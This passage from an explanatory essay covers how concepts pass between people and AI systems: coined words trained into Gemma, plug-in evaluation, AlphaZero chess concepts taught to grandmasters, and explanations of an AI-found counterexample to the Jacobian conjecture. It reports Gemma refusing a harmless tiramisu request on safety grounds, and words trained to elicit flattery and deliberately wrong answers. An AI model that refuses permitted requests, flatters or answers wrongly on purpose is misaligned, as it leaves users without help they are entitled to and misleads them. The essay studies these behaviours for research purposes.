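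Another commenter objects that an AI also has to predict people. Treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to do that, so the AI should represent human values fairly explicitly. This is a good reason to expect the concepts to be somewhere in the AI, but an overseer would still have to find those concepts, and the AI need not adopt the values it represents. If Yudkowsky is right about the two groups, finding human chess concepts in AlphaZero is weak evidence about the concepts that matter most for oversight.

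### Training a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining words for concepts that people and machines don't share. A language model represents each word, or part of a word, by an embedding, which is a list of numbers that the rest of the network takes as input. They add a word to the model's vocabulary as follows:

1. Create a new word and give it an embedding, either random or copied from an existing word.
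2. Write prompts that contain the word, such as a request for a recipe with an instruction that uses the word.
3. Pair each prompt with a response that fits the intended concept and one that doesn't.
4. Adjust the embedding to make the model favour the fitting responses. Leave every other number in the model unchanged.

Because the rest of the model stays fixed, it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

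They first used the method to teach human concepts to Gemma, a small language model made by Google. For the length word, they replaced "ensure" with the new word in instructions such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Gemma never met the length requirements in the test with the ordinary instruction, but it met them much more often with the new word.

The diversity word was meant to make repeated answers differ. In the test, Gemma guessed a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time, but Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. The diversity word made its guesses much more varied.

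A third word was meant to convey a concept in the other direction, from machine to human. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained the word on pairs of its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When then asked for an "extremely good" answer, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma gave its responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when asked for an "extremely not good" one. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. The refusal was informative because Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores. But people learned this by reading the responses, which the word only helped to produce.

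Hewitt and colleagues answer the objection that English already has enough words because a long description can stand in for a missing one. They reply that it would be cumbersome to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one, and that we couldn't form words like "houseboat". This shows that a word is worth defining if we use it often, but it doesn't show that the existing vocabulary couldn't express the concept.

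### What the model says its words mean

In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts in a newer version of Gemma, then asked the model to explain them. They asked for synonyms and posed open questions, such as what kind of response the word describes. Gemini, a stronger model, condensed the answers into one long description.

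To check these explanations, the researchers used what they call plug-in evaluation: they replaced the new word in a prompt with its description or synonym and measured whether the model still behaved the same way. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples each version closed. A figure above 100% means the responses went further than the examples.

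| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the descriptions worked nearly as well as the words, which is surprising because the training examples never described the concepts. But for the frequent use of "like", the description recovered less than a third of the effect.

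A description can score highly without conveying the concept to a person. For the word trained on wrong answers, the description was an instruction to give unhelpful replies, often "a single, randomly selected word". Such replies are wrong, which helps to explain the score of 127%, but someone who read the description would learn a concept closer to "gibberish" than to "incorrect".

In an earlier, informal experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned from one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini's median response from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never seen the trained word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It is a small example of two models sharing an association that people don't have, although both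 models come from Google and may have learned it from similar data.

New words can also work in combination. The researchers trained three together, for short answers, for answers with more numbers in them, and for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability. When a prompt asked for all three, the combined success score was 0.48, compared with 0.39 when the prompt contained five examples instead. The examples worked better for short answers alone (0.92, compared with 0.74 for the words). The words' main advantage was on the third concept, which people would find hard to describe, where the score was 0.67 with the word and 0.28 with examples.

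### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught people some of AlphaZero's concepts without using any words. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal space and looked for directions that could explain its plans. AlphaZero looks ahead by exploring many possible sequences of moves. For each position, the researchers compared the sequence it preferred with worse ones from the same search. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that solves this problem:

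minimize the sum of |vᵢ|, subject to v · zₜ(preferred) ≥ v · zₜ(worse) at every step t

Here zₜ is the network's internal state after t moves, and v · zₜ is a weighted sum of the numbers in it. The concept is therefore at least as present throughout the preferred sequence as in the worse ones. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something. Minimizing the sum keeps most of the weights at zero, so each concept uses only a small part of the network.

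This produced many candidate concepts, some of which people already knew or which applied to only one position. The researchers first tested whether they could teach each concept to another AI. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

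The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and then from those in human games, and kept the concepts they could rebuild more accurately from AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They first tried about four puzzles per concept. Next, they saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, with no name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

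| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but this looks too small, since such a mixture of gains and losses implies at least 0.3. Even so, chance would seldom produce a gain this large.

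What the grandmasters learned is less clear. They may simply have realized that the answers would be strange and started looking for less natural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players this strong, because they routinely look for such moves anyway. The experiment with AI students included a comparison group trained on random positions, which helped separate learning a concept from general improvement, but the human experiment had no such group.

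One of the concepts involved provoking a small weakness in the opponent's position and exploiting it much later, in one case by sacrificing the queen. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept but warn that their description may not capture all of it. If the grandmaster did learn it, they learned something from the examples that nobody has yet put into words.

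### Three factors of a cubic

In mathematics, people can sometimes check an AI's result completely before they understand it. A polynomial map takes some numbers and returns equally many, each calculated by addition and multiplication. It is locally invertible if no two inputs that are close enough together give the same output. The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 implied that a polynomial map with this property everywhere never gives the same output twice, even for inputs that are far apart. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with the AI model Fable:

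F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

A short calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches space near each point, is −2 everywhere, so the map is locally invertible. Yet it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). An entry dated the next day, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), checks the example in the proof software Isabelle.

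The formula is short and certainly correct, but it doesn't show why it works. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), writes that it looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant could have had about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, but they all cancel. Tao tries to explain the example with as few such coincidences as possible.

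Tao's explanation, which builds on work by others, starts by multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic. Any of the three factors of (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can serve as L, with the product of the other two as Q. So three pairs give the same cubic, which is why three points collide.

The same picture explains why nearby pairs (L, Q) have different products. Suppose L is t − 1 and Q is (t − 2)(t − 3). If we change both slightly, the product will have roots near 1, 2 and 3, and we know the root near 1 came from L. The product therefore identifies the pair, as long as L and Q share no root. Tao imposes a condition that ensures this and fixes their scale.

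The last step is to cut the problem down to three dimensions and show that the remaining pairs can be relabelled, using polynomials, as ordinary three-dimensional space. There are essentially three ways to make the cut, and only one works. Tao checked that it works by calculating in coordinates, but had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation. Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026), in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, later proved a general criterion for when such a space is ordinary space, and used it to show geometrically why this cut works and the others fail.

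Tao's explanation is much longer than the formula. It helps because it uses concepts that mathematicians already have, such as roots and factors, to give reasons for facts that the calculation only confirms. But which concepts are familiar depends on the reader. Tao deliberately used little algebraic geometry and wrote part of the argument in the notation of analysis, whereas van Dobben de Bruyn wrote for algebraic geometers.

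A different explanation has also led to new examples. It starts from the fact that two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it, so a map that sweeps out a curve's tangent lines reaches some points more than once. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, extended this idea to more dimensions. Some of the resulting maps in four and five dimensions are not just the earlier examples with extra coordinates. AI helped with the proofs, but according to Gao, the main idea was Gao's own. By contrast, *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen) explains which combinations of variables appear in Fable's formula but not their coefficients.

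These mathematicians explained Fable's result, not how Fable found it. Tao's use of factors is not evidence that the model used them. People can therefore learn from a machine's discovery without sharing the concepts that produced it.

### A concept or a tendency

A coined word may convey a concept or merely name a tendency. Suppose researchers call AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices "zeroing". Saying that AlphaZero gave up its queen because it was zeroing would explain no more than "Depathapy" explained Randy's behaviour. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that a new word reduces bias by reminding us that a machine's concept may differ from ours. That is plausible, but the experiments on naming suggest that a new word can also make people believe in a common cause that nobody has found.

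Convergence carries a similar risk, because a familiar word can hide differences between a person's concept and a machine's. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity matched the positive or negative tone of a text reasonably well. A reader who sees that label may assume the neuron responds to everything people mean by sentiment, and to nothing else.

Controlling a model with a word doesn't by itself show that a person shares the concept. Anyone can type "lack" and get a shorter answer without understanding what the word means to the model. Plug-in evaluation has the same limitation because it tests whether a description works on a model, not what a person learns from it.

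A better test is to ask people to predict new cases. One group could study a word with its description, another could see the word alone, and a third could see ordinary examples of the model's behaviour. All three would then predict how the model will respond to new prompts containing the word. If the word and description convey a concept, the first group should do best. For the chess concepts, researchers could give some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and see whether they improve as much as grandmasters who study positions that illustrate a concept.

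The new cases must be ones where the possible meanings give different answers, or they will be as uninformative as emeralds examined before 2030. The word trained on one-sentence answers could mean "one sentence" or "few words", and most of its training examples probably fitted both. A request to name all fifty US states would help to tell them apart, because a complete list can be a single sentence but can't be very short. People should also be able to recognize when a concept doesn't apply. A chess player who has learned when to sacrifice the queen should not do it in a similar-looking position where the sacrifice loses.
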